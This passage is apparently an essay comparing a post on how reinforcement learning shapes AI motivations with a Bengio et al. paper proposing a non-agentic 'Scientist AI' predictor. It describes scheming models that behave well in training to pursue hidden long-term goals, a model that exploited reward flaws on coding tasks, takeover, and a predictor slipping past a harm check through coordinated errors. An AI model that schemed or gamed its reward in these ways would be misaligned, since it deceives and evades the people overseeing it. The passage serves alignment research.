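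*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how aims might develop in such a network. It treats an AI's decisions as the combined effect of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions in some contexts, such as one that makes a robot reach for rubbish when it sees some. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, strengthens the patterns that lead to high reward. A pattern counts as a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to a particular result.

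The post describes several kinds of motivation that could earn the highest possible reward. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, influence or something closely tied to them. *Schemers* have some other long-term goal and behave well in training because staying in use will help them achieve it. A schemer follows the same plan as a malign hypothesis, but it doesn't need a share in a mixture because it can control the whole network's behaviour.

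A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower motivations that together earn high reward, and it is the closest of these to a bag of heuristics. Its motivations may depend on context, as in a model that exploited flaws in its reward on coding tasks but behaved well in chat. The post describes some kludges that would lead an AI to take over the world if it got the chance, and others that would leave it behaving much as it did in training. According to the post, varied training should favour general motivations, since these also help in situations for which the AI has no narrow rule yet, though narrow rules are faster to apply.

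The post acknowledges that it defines motivation broadly enough to describe any behaviour. Describing a network as a patchwork of motivations is therefore not evidence that it has aims in the ordinary sense. The post's model is useful for explaining which patterns training would strengthen, and it applies most directly when training rewards a network for the results of its actions.

A pure predictor may give such patterns less opportunity. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a system whose training never depends on the effects of its predictions. It learns from a fixed dataset that records most texts as claims somebody made, not as facts. It estimates the probability that a statement about the world is true, aiming to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Before releasing an answer, it uses the same predictor to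 estimate how much the release would raise the risk of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get past this check. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors do this and that nothing in their kind of training favours those few. They prove that, under these and other assumptions, training is unlikely to produce one.

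The main uncertainty is whether coordinated errors are as rare as supposed. Suppose that causing harm requires wrong answers to twenty particular questions. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all twenty were wrong would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But a single aim could produce all twenty errors, so the actual chance depends mainly on how often training would produce a network with such an aim.

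*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a different count to support the opposite conclusion. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which the post treats as a reason to expect schemers more than fitness-seekers. A commenter objected that such counts are valid only if they account for which networks training tends to find. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this objection by considering how probable each predictor is at the start of training, but they argue that dangerous predictors are rare without measuring how rare.

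Their result doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes, and they specify what the data preparation must achieve but don't give a complete method for it. They also measure safety against the ideal Bayesian posterior, not against the truth. If malign hypotheses held much of the weight in that posterior, a predictor that approximated it perfectly would reproduce their false predictions, even if the network had no aims of its own.
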